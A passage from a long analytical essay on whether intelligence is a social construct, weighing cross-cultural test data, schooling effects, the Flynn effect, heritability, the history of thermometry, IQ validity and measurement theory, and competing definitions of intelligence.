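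Warne said in a statement from UVU, his university in Utah, that they had looked for places where a Western peculiarity would be least likely to appear. Some of the data came from researchers who doubted that *g* mattered. In a separate study, *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between the tests were positive. If the positive manifold were purely a product of Western culture, it should have been missing from many more of these samples.

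But this result is easier to get than it sounds, because a researcher who gives a few similar tests will probably find one factor. The sample with the strongest first factor took only four tests, three of them written tests of verbal content. Because the tests differed between samples, the general factors found in the 94 samples may not be the same factor. Warne stresses that the study can't be used to compare levels of ability between societies. Like other evidence of positive correlations, it also can't be used to tell a single general ability from abilities that overlap or help each other grow.

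Many researchers also brought their tests, or the test formats, from elsewhere. In Zambia, six-year-olds asked to continue patterns of printed shapes averaged 2.7 correct answers out of 10. A similar group averaged 4.5 when the same patterns were made of familiar objects. Serpell had earlier asked Zambian and English children to copy shapes. The English children did better with pencil and paper, the Zambian children did better with strips of wire, and the two groups did equally well with clay.

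An unfamiliar test format can lower everyone's score without creating correlations between tests. But if some children in a village have handled pencils and printed pictures and others haven't, the first group will have an advantage on every paper test, and that will create correlations. Uneven schooling could do the same. A better test of whether schools produce the positive manifold would use people who all had the same amount of schooling, or none. At least one of the three unclear samples came from the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian lowlands and have had little schooling. One sample proves nothing, but constructionists should look for evidence in populations like this.

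### Skills that tests reward and skills that they miss

*The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared children with very different amounts of schooling on tasks that psychologists use to measure control of attention. The children sorted cards by one feature and then by another, repeated lists of words backward, and made a fist when the experimenter showed an open palm. The study included 76 children from Britain, 73 Tsimane children, and 134 from the Kunene region on the border of Namibia and Angola, of whom 70 went to school and 64 didn't.

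Children with little or no schooling responded very differently from the British children, and on some tasks the difference was in kind rather than degree. The British group was younger on average, so age can't explain its advantage, though families who bring their children to a university science event may be unusual. The two Kunene groups are a better comparison because they came from the same closely related communities, although the children were not randomly assigned to school.

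The unschooled children didn't necessarily lack self-control. Kroupin and colleagues describe an older study of Kpelle farmers in Liberia, who could all sort a set of cards once. When asked to sort the same cards in a new way, 35 percent didn't, and 84 percent never made a third sort. Yet these adults ran farms and households. On tasks with less arbitrary rules, groups of mostly unschooled adults have outperformed schooled Westerners. Some ability to control one's attention probably develops everywhere, but the habit of following arbitrary rules like these seems to develop only with something like a school. That habit is a good candidate for causal construction, and it gives people an advantage on many mental tests.

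In the best-known study of a skill that intelligence tests miss, *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence* (2001), Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 Kenyan children aged 12 to 15 on their knowledge of herbal medicines. This knowledge was useful because most of the children had parasitic infections at any given time. Children who knew more about herbs did no better on academic tests, and did significantly worse on some, even after the researchers allowed for family background. Curry reports that herbal knowledge was unrelated to abstract reasoning and that the negative correlation was with English vocabulary. Sternberg and his colleagues suggest that children who spent more time on schoolwork had less time to learn about plants.

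Sternberg argues in *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* that intelligence is the ability to adapt to one's environment, so how people rank in intelligence depends on where they live. Someone who instead defines intelligence as the ability to learn could say that the herb test measured what children had the chance to learn, as a baseball quiz would in Ohio. To decide between these views, researchers would need to teach all the children the same remedies and see who learned fastest.

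The herb study is also less independent of the Luo research than it looks. Warne and Burningham concluded that the two articles describe the same children. They couldn't use the correlations in the article on Luo concepts because those were mathematically inconsistent, which can happen when researchers calculate different correlations from different subsets of people. They did find a general factor in the data from the herb study. This is compatible with the study's own result, because one test can correlate only weakly with the others even when most of them share a general factor.

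### What a year of school does

People with more education have higher IQs. This could be because education raises IQ or because children who do well on tests stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined studies that try to separate these explanations. The studies used three designs and covered 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people in total.

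| Design | Whom researchers compare | Gain per extra year of education | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control for earlier scores | Adults with similar scores in youth but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points | Something else, such as ambition, may have affected both education and later scores |
| Change in the law | People who went to school before and after a country required more schooling | 2.1 IQ points | The estimate applies only to pupils who would otherwise have left early |
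| School-entry date | Children of nearly the same age in neighboring grades | 5.2 IQ points | No study checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood |

The second design works because pupils don't choose when the law changes. Suppose a new law keeps half of all pupils in school for one more year, and the age group's average score rises by one point. If the other half gained nothing, the pupils who stayed must have gained two points on average. Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, but its municipalities made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men from places that had made the change with those from places that hadn't. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised the men's scores on the army's test by 3.7 points.

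The third design uses the cutoff date for starting school. Children born just before the date start a year earlier than those born just after it. Researchers measure how much scores rise with age within a grade, then how much higher the next grade scores than age alone would predict. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age did.

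Some of the large gain in this design reflects what schools teach directly, since the gain was 6.2 points on tests of subjects such as reading and arithmetic and 3.8 on other tests. Nobody knows whether the gains accumulate from year to year, so multiplying 5.2 by twelve years does not show that school adds 62 points. In the studies that controlled for earlier scores, the gain per year of schooling was about 2.2 points for people tested at age 18 but 0.5 for those tested at 83. The studies of legal changes found no such decline with age.

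Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't determine whether education raises *g* or only the scores on particular tests, because few of the studies they reviewed had measured *g*. The distinction matters mainly to those who think *g* is a cause of test scores rather than an index of them, since coaching can raise a score without raising the ability behind it.

Schooling is the best evidence for the claim that social conditions cause some people to score higher than others. People in the same country get different amounts of it, and governments can change how much they get. As a rough calculation, if years of education have a standard deviation of 2.5 and each year adds 2 points, differences in education would produce a standard deviation of 5 points in scores. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, and variance is the square of the standard deviation, so education would account for 5²/15², or 11 percent,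 of the variance in IQ. That is a substantial share, but other factors would account for most of the variance. The calculation assumes that education is unrelated to everything else that affects scores, and it ignores school quality.

### Rising and falling scores

Test makers reset the average IQ to 100 whenever they update a test, which hides any change in how well people do. James Flynn found the change by comparing people from different years on the same questions or norms. In 1987 he reported large gains in 14 countries. Dutch conscripts' scores on a version of Raven's matrices, for instance, had risen by about 20 points in 30 years. Two large reviews have since found an average rise of about three points per decade, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men.

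This rise is probably not simply a rise in intelligence. Three points per decade for 70 years comes to 21 points, so a person who was average at the start would get an IQ of 79 by the later norms, lower than about 92 percent of people. It is hard to believe that the average adult in the 1930s was that unintelligent. The gains have also been uneven, about twice as large on tests of abstract reasoning as on tests of knowledge.

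Flynn thought people had become used to solving different kinds of problems. Someone in 1900 who was asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Saying that both are mammals would earn more credit on a test, and schools and office work encourage that kind of answer. Curry agrees, and concludes that people today are better prepared than their grandparents for different problems, though not smarter in every sense.

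In several countries, scores have stopped rising or begun to fall. Some writers blamed this on immigration or on less able people having more children. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested these explanations in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using the scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Scores began to decline with men born after 1975 (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, 2019). The rise and the fall both appeared among brothers with the same parents, which wouldn't happen if the trend came only from a change in which families had children. Bratsberg and Rogeberg conclude that any genetic effects were negligible, but their method can't identify which environmental change was responsible.

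Some of the change in scores between generations may come from the tests themselves. A question measures the same thing in two generations only if equally able people from each are equally likely to get it right. A vocabulary question fails this condition if the word has gone out of use, and an arithmetic question may fail it once everyone has a calculator. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, mentions outdated vocabulary and reliance on digital tools as explanations for the decline in Norwegian scores. It also describes a recent study that attributes the changing scores to changes in the tests' properties and to people becoming more specialized.

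Specialization might weaken the correlations between abilities. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the positive correlations between different tests (the positive manifold) weakened. If other countries show the same pattern, it would be some of the best evidence that social conditions affect how strongly people's abilities are correlated, as well as how well they perform. The rise in average scores alone can't show that social conditions affect these correlations, or why one person scores higher than another of the same age.

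### Heritability

People who object to calling intelligence a social construct often point out that IQ is heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in a particular population at a particular time, that goes with genetic differences between people. If *V*ᴳ is the variance that goes with genetic differences and *V*ᴱ is the rest, then in the simplest case

heritability = *V*ᴳ / (*V*ᴳ + *V*ᴱ).

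Researchers often estimate the heritability of IQ from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so doubling the difference between the IQ correlations for the two kinds of twins gives a rough estimate. If identical twins' IQs correlate at 0.75 and fraternal twins' at 0.5, heritability is about 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. This method assumes that parents and teachers don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their scores. Estimates in wealthy countries tend to be around 0.5, lower for children and higher for adults.

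Heritability describes a population, not how much of one person's IQ comes from genes, and it can change without any change in genes. Suppose *V*ᴳ and *V*ᴱ are both 112.5, so that they add up to the usual IQ variance of 225. If a government makes all schools equally good and *V*ᴱ falls to 60, heritability rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. So a high value may mean that a society has removed many of the social causes of unequal scores.

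High heritability doesn't rule out social causes. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Those children would read badly, and a twin study would count the difference as genetic because red hair is genetic. The government could remove the difference by letting them attend school. Kroupin and colleagues note that performance on tasks like card sorting is also highly heritable, but most research on those tasks comes from countries where everyone goes to school, so it can't show how people perform without schooling.

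Low heritability wouldn't prove the constructionist right either. Genes cause people to grow fingers, but the number of fingers a person has shows low heritability because most of the variation comes from accidents. Low heritability of IQ could result from schools, but also from infections before birth, chance events as the brain develops, or unreliable tests.

Heritability has even less bearing on whether social relations are part of what intelligence is. Being a professional basketball player is probably quite heritable, because tall parents tend to have tall children, yet nobody could be one without the rules of basketball and teams that pay people to play. Conversely, scars have low heritability, although whether something is a scar doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

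### Height

Height illustrates the difference between what society shapes and what it constitutes. It is about 80 percent heritable in wealthy countries, but average height has changed a great deal. South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 centimeters taller than those born a century earlier, mainly because of better food and less disease. North Koreans are shorter than South Koreans, despite having much the same ancestry. Economic policy has therefore made some people taller than others, so height is socially constructed in the causal sense.

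A woman who is 170 centimeters tall would be the same height alone on an island. People chose the centimeter, and they choose whom to compare her with when they call her tall, so she can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. The word "tall" depends on a standard, much as Curry says "intelligent" does, but her height is not a social relation. Defenders of the constitutive claim about intelligence therefore need more than evidence that schools change scores, or that people in Usenge and San Jose apply different standards.

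The comparison with height also has a limit. A centimeter is the same length now as it was in 1900, so we can measure how much taller South Koreans have become. IQ has no such fixed unit, and people have gained much more on matrices than in vocabulary. To say how much more intelligent people have become, psychologists would first have to decide how much each kind of gain counts.

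## Whether something can be measured before it is defined

People could measure height long before they had a theory of growth, because they could stand a child against a marked stick. Psychologists can't measure intelligence this directly. They infer it from test answers, so they need to know how the answers depend on intelligence, and that seems to require knowing what intelligence is. This is an example of what philosophers call the coordination problem, in which scientists need a theory of a quantity to check the instrument and a working instrument to test the theory. Physicists had the same problem with temperature, and they made good thermometers before they had defined temperature.

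### How thermometers improved

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in a 2004 book. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, gives the problem in four steps:

1. Scientists want to measure a quantity *X*, such as temperature.
2. They can't observe *X* directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, *Y*, such as the height of mercury in a tube.
3. To do this they need a law that gives *X* as a function of *Y*.
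4. They can't test the law, because they would already have to know the values of *X*.

The problem was a practical one. Suppose three people fill tubes with different liquids, mark each tube 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between the marks into 100 equal degrees. If they then put all three thermometers into the same baths, they get these readings:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
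|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly as it gets hotter, but finding out which one would require a thermometer already known to be accurate.

Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this in 1772 by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He reasoned that the mixture's temperature must be halfway between the two, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton thought such mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy thought they were cooler. Both relied on theories in which heat was a substance called caloric, which doesn't exist.

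In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault made progress by setting these theories aside. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree, since a thing can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees. The test showed which instruments could not be right, but it didn't prove that air thermometers gave the true temperature, because another type might have been just as consistent and given different readings.

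Regnault's procedure was partly circular. He used mercury thermometers, a type he had discredited, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes attached to his air thermometer. This caused little error, because the tubes held hardly any air and mercury thermometers were nearly accurate at those temperatures.

Scientists also had to find fixed points for the scale. According to NYU, early thermometer makers used melting butter, deep cellars and the hottest water a hand could bear. Even boiling water was unreliable. After De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, the water did not boil until it reached 112 degrees. The temperature of steam turned out to be steadier, though only because ordinary air contains dust.

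People first trusted these instruments because they roughly agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, and later used them to correct that feeling. If a man puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, so he believes the thermometer instead. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on an earlier one and can also correct it.

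In 1848, more than a century after Fahrenheit made his thermometers, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. The lack of a definition at an early stage is therefore not, by itself, an objection to a measurement. Intelligence tests have now existed for about as long as the time between Fahrenheit's thermometers and Thomson's definition, so it is fair to ask whether psychologists have made similar progress.

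### Degenerate bootstrapping

Akbay accepts that every science has to start with poor instruments and vague ideas and use each to improve the other, which he calls bootstrapping. In thermometry, this led to a theory that could explain why some thermometers were wrong. In intelligence research, he argues, psychologists mostly adjusted tests to fit other tests, which he calls degenerate bootstrapping.

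Much of his evidence concerns validation. In 1919 Terman cited the similar results different examiners got with his test as strong evidence that it was valid. When he and Merrill revised the test in 1937, they judged the new version by how well it agreed with the old one. Wechsler pointed out that a correlation with an older test is worth only as much as the older test. He also asked how school progress could serve as a check when Binet had designed his scale to improve on teachers' opinions, but Wechsler then used the same kinds of evidence for his own scale.

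Akbay questions whether school grades are an outside check on intelligence tests, arguing that school exams contain similar tasks, so a pupil who reads quickly and is used to working alone on paper will do well on both.

He finds the same circularity in the theories. Researchers extract factors from test scores and name them by looking at the tests. For example, they call a factor "verbal ability" because the tests most closely related to it contain words, not because they have found a process in the mind that handles words. Test makers then judge new tests by how well they measure these factors. When Alan Kaufman based a set of tests for children on a theory of how the brain processes information, critics complained that it didn't measure the standard factors, whereas in thermometry a better theory could overrule the instruments.

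Akbay is right that agreement between tests counts for less when the tests are alike. Regnault changed the glass and the density of the air, which should have made no difference, and checked whether the readings changed. Comparing two vocabulary tests with different words is a much weaker check, closer to comparing two mercury thermometers made of the same glass. But Regnault's use of mercury shows that it can be reasonable to rely on an old instrument to check a new one, if other evidence could have exposed an error.

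Intelligence research has sometimes produced such evidence. Flynn's discovery that scores had been rising for decades surprised most psychologists and made them reconsider what the tests measured. Completely circular research shouldn't produce a surprise like that, though Akbay could fairly answer that no theory of intelligence had predicted it. Mutualism, the theory that abilities help each other grow, also makes predictions about children's development that do not follow from the original correlations. Akbay says his diagnosis doesn't apply to neighboring fields, and he might assign this work to one of them. But if he assigned every success to a neighboring field, his diagnosis would become hard to refute.

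### Looking in the brain

Akbay makes a partial exception for brain research. In 2007 Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory, which attributes differences in *g* to a network of 14 areas, mostly in the parietal and frontal parts of the cortex, and to the connections between them. Areas toward the back and sides of the brain first process what a person sees and hears. Parietal and temporal areas then combine this information, and frontal areas use it to test hypotheses and make decisions.

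In 1988, Haier scanned people's brains while they worked on Raven's matrices and found less activity in those who scored higher. This suggested that more intelligent people have more efficient brains. Later results were mixed. In one study, men who were better at math showed more brain activity while working on math problems from a college entrance test, but women showed no relationship. In another, people with high IQs showed more activity in the relevant networks when the task was hard, and less activity elsewhere. People with the same IQ can also differ considerably in brain size, cortical thickness and patterns of activity.

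Test makers did not build these facts about brains into their tests, so Akbay thinks the facts could offer a way out of the circle. But researchers still tend to decide which brain features matter by looking for correlations with IQ. If they combined those features into a new score, they would probably check it against IQ too, which would make the reasoning circular again.

A brain measure that could correct test scores, as the thermometer corrected judgments of temperature made by touch, would be better evidence of progress. Suppose two girls get the same score on a puzzle test, but scans suggest that one reasoned her way through and the other recognized familiar patterns. If researchers could then predict which girl would struggle with unfamiliar puzzles, they would have learned something the score didn't show. Serpico reports that most of the mental and neural measures proposed so far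 correlate only moderately with *g*.

### Predicting work and death

Defenders of the tests have a good reply to Akbay, which is that the scores predict things outside school, whatever they measure. The usual example is job performance. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between tests of general mental ability and performance at work at 0.51, and psychologists cited that figure for more than twenty years. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), lowered the estimate to 0.31.

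The reduction comes mainly from a dispute about a correction. A company can't see how the applicants it rejected would have performed. If it hires the top half of applicants by test score, the standard deviation of scores among the people it hires is only 60 percent of that among all applicants. This narrower range makes the test look less useful than it is. A correlation of 0.20 between scores and performance among employees would imply one of about 0.32 among all applicants.

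In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that about 80 percent of the studies tested people who already had the job. Their employers had usually chosen them in some other way, such as by interview. If interview ratings and test scores correlate at 0.5 or less, hiring by interview reduces the spread of test scores by no more than about a tenth, unless the employer is extremely selective. Earlier researchers had applied a large correction to every study.

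*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) estimates a still lower correlation, 0.22, using data from this century. Squaring the three correlations gives the share of variance in performance associated with test scores, which falls from 26 percent to 10 and then to 5. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, correlate with performance at 0.42.

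Oh, Le and Roth (2023) dispute these figures in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenging the reasons for leaving out the correction in studies of current employees. However, Steel and Fariborzi (2024) found in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* that researchers had overestimated the correlation by comparing employees with the whole nation instead of with recent local applicants.

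In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) object more to how researchers measured performance, usually by asking supervisors. In a set of older studies they reanalyzed, ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings but at 0.49 with tests in which employees carried out parts of the job. In research for the US Army, the correlation was 0.15 with ratings and more than 0.6 with measures of soldiers' proficiency.

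This objection is reasonable because a supervisor's opinion has many of the faults Binet found in teachers' opinions. But the Army's proficiency measures included written tests of job knowledge, so Akbay could say that one test was again predicting another. He would find it harder to dismiss another result Cucina and Hayes emphasize. Among nearly 15,000 people, reasoning scores correlated at 0.27 with how well they could hit a stationary target with a handgun. The argument over hiring continues, and in 2025 Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues again defended the use of the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

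Income and occupation are weaker evidence than performance within a job. If universities and employers select people by test scores, high scorers will end up in better jobs even if the tests measure nothing useful. Part of the correlation between IQ and success would then result from social practices.

Mortality is a better check because test scores aren't used to decide who dies. In 2011 Catherine Calvin and her colleagues combined 16 studies covering 1.1 million people, most of whom had taken a test when they were young. Over the following 17 to 69 years, each additional standard deviation in test score went with a 24 percent lower risk of dying. Someone with an IQ of 115 had about 76 percent of the risk of someone with an IQ of 100, and at an IQ of 130 it would be about 58 percent (0.76²). Adjusting for childhood social class made almost no difference.

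Calvin and others later studied about 66,000 people born in Scotland in 1936, nearly all of whom had taken the same test at age 11. By age 79, those with higher scores were less likely to have died of heart disease, strokes or respiratory disease. Death rates from cancers unrelated to smoking hardly differed.

Test makers did not choose questions in order to predict heart disease, so the scores must carry some information about people's lives beyond the tests. School may still be part of the explanation. In the studies that allowed for education, the connection between scores and mortality shrank by about half. People who score well tend to stay in school longer, find safer jobs and smoke less. (Allowing for education may also hide part of the effect of ability, if ability is one reason why people stay in school.)

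However, prediction doesn't show what a test measures. A weak grip and living in a poor neighborhood also predict an early death. The evidence on work and death counts against the idea that intelligence tests predict only other tests, but it doesn't answer Akbay's complaint about the missing theory.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed that, for testing purposes, intelligence should simply mean what the tests test, so that testers would not need a theory of it. He wanted to stop them from claiming more than their results could support, at least until research justified a broader definition, though people often quote his proposal as a joke or a confession.

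Boring accepted that this definition would leave things out. Critics had complained that tests were unfair to people who think slowly but carefully. He compared such people to cars that have to climb a hill in low gear. They reach the top, but by then "their powerful rivals are on and somewhere else." If they ride more smoothly, he considered that a special ability, not intelligence as the tests test it.

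This is an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman defended such definitions for all of science in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that he considered length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing pulses of light to be, strictly, two different concepts. In the same way, a Wechsler test and Raven's matrices would define two different intelligences, and every revision of either test would define another. Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name where two procedures agree to within experimental error, but two intelligence tests can easily differ by nine points for the same person, which is a large gap to attribute to error.

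A bigger problem with defining intelligence as whatever a test tests is that the test can never be wrong. Suppose a publisher misprints the answer key, so that one question gives a point for a wrong answer and none for the right one. By this definition, people who gave that wrong answer have shown more intelligence than people who gave the right one. Everyone would call the key a mistake, but they can only do so if they have some idea of intelligence apart from the test.

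An operational definition also makes explanations empty. "She did well on the test because she is intelligent" would mean she did well because she is the sort of person who does well on it. Akbay cites the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin, who complained that testers defined intelligence by the tests but then treated the scores as measurements of a real mental power.

Under Boring's definition, people decide which abilities count as intelligence when they write the tests, but this doesn't make the abilities themselves social.

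### Whether intelligence is a quantity

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell thinks psychologists have skipped the more basic step of testing whether attributes like intelligence are quantities, which come in amounts that can be added and compared as ratios. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he argues that psychologists assume they are, that nobody has critically tested this assumption, and that psychologists avoided testing it by adopting an unusual definition of measurement. He calls this a pathology of science because the field accepted a hypothesis without seriously testing it and then ignored that it had done so.

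The psychologist S. S. Stevens defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to things according to rules. This definition is very permissive. A teacher who gives each pupil a locker number has followed a rule, but it makes no sense to ask whether pupil 40 has twice as much of anything as pupil 20.

Length is clearly a quantity. Two rods laid end to end are longer than either one alone, and their order doesn't matter. If one rod is longer than another, some third length exactly makes up the difference. Because of these facts, we can say that one rod is twice as long as another when two copies of the shorter rod match the longer one. Nobody can join minds in this way, since two six-year-olds working together don't reason like a twelve-year-old.

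Nobody can join temperatures either, since pouring together two buckets of water at 30 degrees doesn't produce water at 60. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that researchers can test for additive structure indirectly, by varying two things at once and looking only at the order of the results. They called this additive conjoint measurement. As an invented example, suppose three groups of pupils try three kinds of puzzle, and the table gives the percentage they solve:

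| | Hard puzzles | Medium puzzles | Easy puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low group | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Middle group | 35 | 50 | 70 |
| High group | 55 | 75 | 90 |

The groups are in the same order on every kind of puzzle. But if a pupil's ability and a puzzle's easiness simply add together, more has to be true. The middle group does better on hard puzzles than the low group does on medium ones (35 to 30). Using *a* for ability and *x* for easiness,

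*a*(middle) + *x*(hard) > *a*(low) + *x*(medium).

The high group does better on medium puzzles than the middle group does on easy ones (75 to 70), so

*a*(high) + *x*(medium) > *a*(middle) + *x*(easy).

Adding the two lines and canceling what appears on both sides leaves

*a*(high) + *x*(hard) > *a*(low) + *x*(easy).

The high group should therefore do better on hard puzzles than the low group does on easy ones. It does worse, 55 to 60, so no set of numbers for ability and easiness can fit this table. If the 55 were a 65, the table would meet the condition researchers call double cancellation, which is one of several that the results have to meet. Michell objects that psychologists calculate with test scores as though such conditions held, when even orderly results like these can break them.

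Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that psychologists do test the assumption when they fit certain statistical models. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the chance *P* that a person answers an item correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability *θ* and the item's difficulty *b*:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *b*.

If Ann's ability is 1 and Bea's is 0, Ann has a 73 percent chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, and Bea has a 50 percent chance. On an item of difficulty 1, their chances are 50 and 27 percent. The gap between them, measured by the left side of the equation, is 1 for both items. Real answers could fail to show a constant gap, so finding one on a test is some evidence of a quantity.

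*The Mystery of Missing Psychometric Corpus* (2026) goes too far, then, in saying that the field has consistently ignored logical criticism of its foundations. But Michell answered this reply. He argued that the Rasch model gets its information about distances from people's inconsistency. If Ann and Bea never made a slip or a lucky guess, each would pass every item below her level and fail every item above it, and their answers would show only the order of people and items. More careful test-taking would then make intelligence less measurable, which would be strange.

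If people can be ranked by intelligence but intelligence doesn't come in amounts, it makes no sense to say that a rise from 70 to 80 equals a rise from 120 to 130, and average gains over the generations are hard to interpret. The rankings would still be meaningful. Geologists rank minerals from 1 to 10 on the Mohs scale by which scratches which, and diamond is harder than quartz even though the steps aren't equal. A ranking is also enough for choosing the top ten applicants. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) treats it as a puzzle that measurements of attributes such as intelligence remain in wide use despite a long history of criticism. The usefulness of rankings may be one reason they do.

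### What makes a test valid

For Cronbach and Meehl, a test is valid to the extent that evidence and theory support reading its scores as a measure of the attribute. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this approach in a 2004 article, "The Concept of Validity". They held that validity requires only that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores, so it doesn't depend on what anyone knows. A thermometer could be valid in 1700, when nobody had a good theory of heat, and a test could be invalid despite many supporting correlations.

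Correlations can mislead. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Shoe size therefore predicts reading scores, but it is not a valid test of reading, because learning to read doesn't make anyone's feet grow. Cronbach and Meehl would reject it too, since a theory of reading predicts that lessons should raise the measure. The two accounts differ when the evidence looks good but the theory behind it is false. The test would then have high construct validity, given what people know, but on the causal account it would have been invalid all along.

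Taken literally, the causal account counts too many tests as valid. Poor eyesight causes children to misread questions and lose points, so by that standard a written vocabulary test would be a valid test of eyesight. Akbay notes that the earliest instruments for temperature also responded to air pressure. Borsboom and his colleagues need to add that the attribute must be the main cause of differences in scores, or that researchers must be able to separate its effects from those of other causes. To establish either, they would need the kind of theory Akbay says is missing.

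IQ tests do fairly well by Cronbach and Meehl's standard, because scores are related to age, schooling and performance at work roughly as psychologists would expect. Whether they meet the causal standard depends on whether a single general ability causes people's scores, which is unknown. If mutualism is correct, there is no such cause, so an IQ test can't be a valid measure of one, though its vocabulary section could still be a valid test of vocabulary.

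The causal standard is more useful in a dispute over whether intelligence is a social construct, because it separates whether the ability exists from how good the evidence for it is. People who argue that intelligence must be a construct because psychologists can't agree on how to measure it treat these as the same question.

### If the measurements fail

If Akbay and Michell were right about everything, and no general ability caused the scores, an IQ would be a number without a clear meaning, and people should be much more reluctant to use it to decide a child's schooling. But it would not follow that society made the abilities the child uses to answer the questions. When thermometers disagreed in the eighteenth century, doctors could not say exactly how hot a feverish patient was, but the fever did not depend on how the thermometers were made.

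Measuring intelligence well wouldn't rule out that it is a social construct, either. Money in a bank account meets every requirement that Michell could make. Two balances of $50 add up to $100, exactly twice as much as either, and everyone agrees on how to find the total. Yet money is the standard example of something that exists only through social practices. Pain, by contrast, doesn't depend on social practices, since a man alone on an island can have a toothache. But nobody has shown that one pain is twice another, and doctors measure it by asking patients for a number from 0 to 10.

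Circular validation does give some support to the separate claim that social institutions shaped the concept of intelligence. If testers had only ever checked their tests against schoolwork, the purposes of schools would explain much of what people now count as intelligence, and other institutions might have led them to count other things. The findings on mortality and marksmanship don't rule this out, because a test built around the needs of schools can still measure abilities that help people follow a doctor's instructions or learn to shoot.

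## What the label adds to a definition

If psychologists agreed on a definition of intelligence, someone could still add "and it is a social construct." Whether that would improve the definition depends on what the definition is for. People need one to decide what counts as intelligence, so that two people looking at the same case reach the same verdict. Test makers need one to choose tasks. Scientists would also like a definition to group things that share an explanation, as chemists' definition of an acid groups substances that react alike for the same reason.

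One definition can't easily do all of this, so Gignac and Szodorai offer two in *Defining Intelligence*. The general one, about achieving new goals, is meant to clarify the idea of intelligence. The one for test makers refers to a standardized task that is new to the test-taker and has objectively correct answers. A test maker who followed it would drop a puzzle that many applicants had already practiced.

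### Three definitions with the label attached

*Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) describes intelligence as a general capability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn quickly, "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts." Sternberg prefers the term "successful intelligence", which he defines as "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life", given your society and culture. Legg and Hutter (2007), who quote him in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where the agent can be a person, an animal or a machine.

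A girl who picks up a new card game after watching one round shows some of what Gottfredson describes. A woman who achieves her goal of playing professional basketball shows successful intelligence, since Sternberg gives basketball as an example, but Gottfredson would want to know how well she reasons off the court. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score under Legg and Hutter's definition because it can only play chess. Adding "and it is a social construct" to each definition would change none of these verdicts.

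Adding one ordinary word can change a definition more than the label does. Gignac and Szodorai criticize Legg and Hutter's definition for not requiring goals to be new to whoever pursues them. If Legg and Hutter added the word "novel", a chess player who won by replaying a game she had memorized would no longer count as showing intelligence.

A constructionist might object that the label does exclude cases if it means that social relations are part of what intelligence is. But the label doesn't specify which relations. Suppose a man has no society and reasons very well. If intelligence partly consists in being good at what one's society values, he isn't intelligent. If it consists in solving problems that some interpreter thinks worth solving, as Curry holds, a visitor could still call him intelligent. The constructionist has to write one of these clauses into the definition, and that clause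 then determines whether the man is intelligent.

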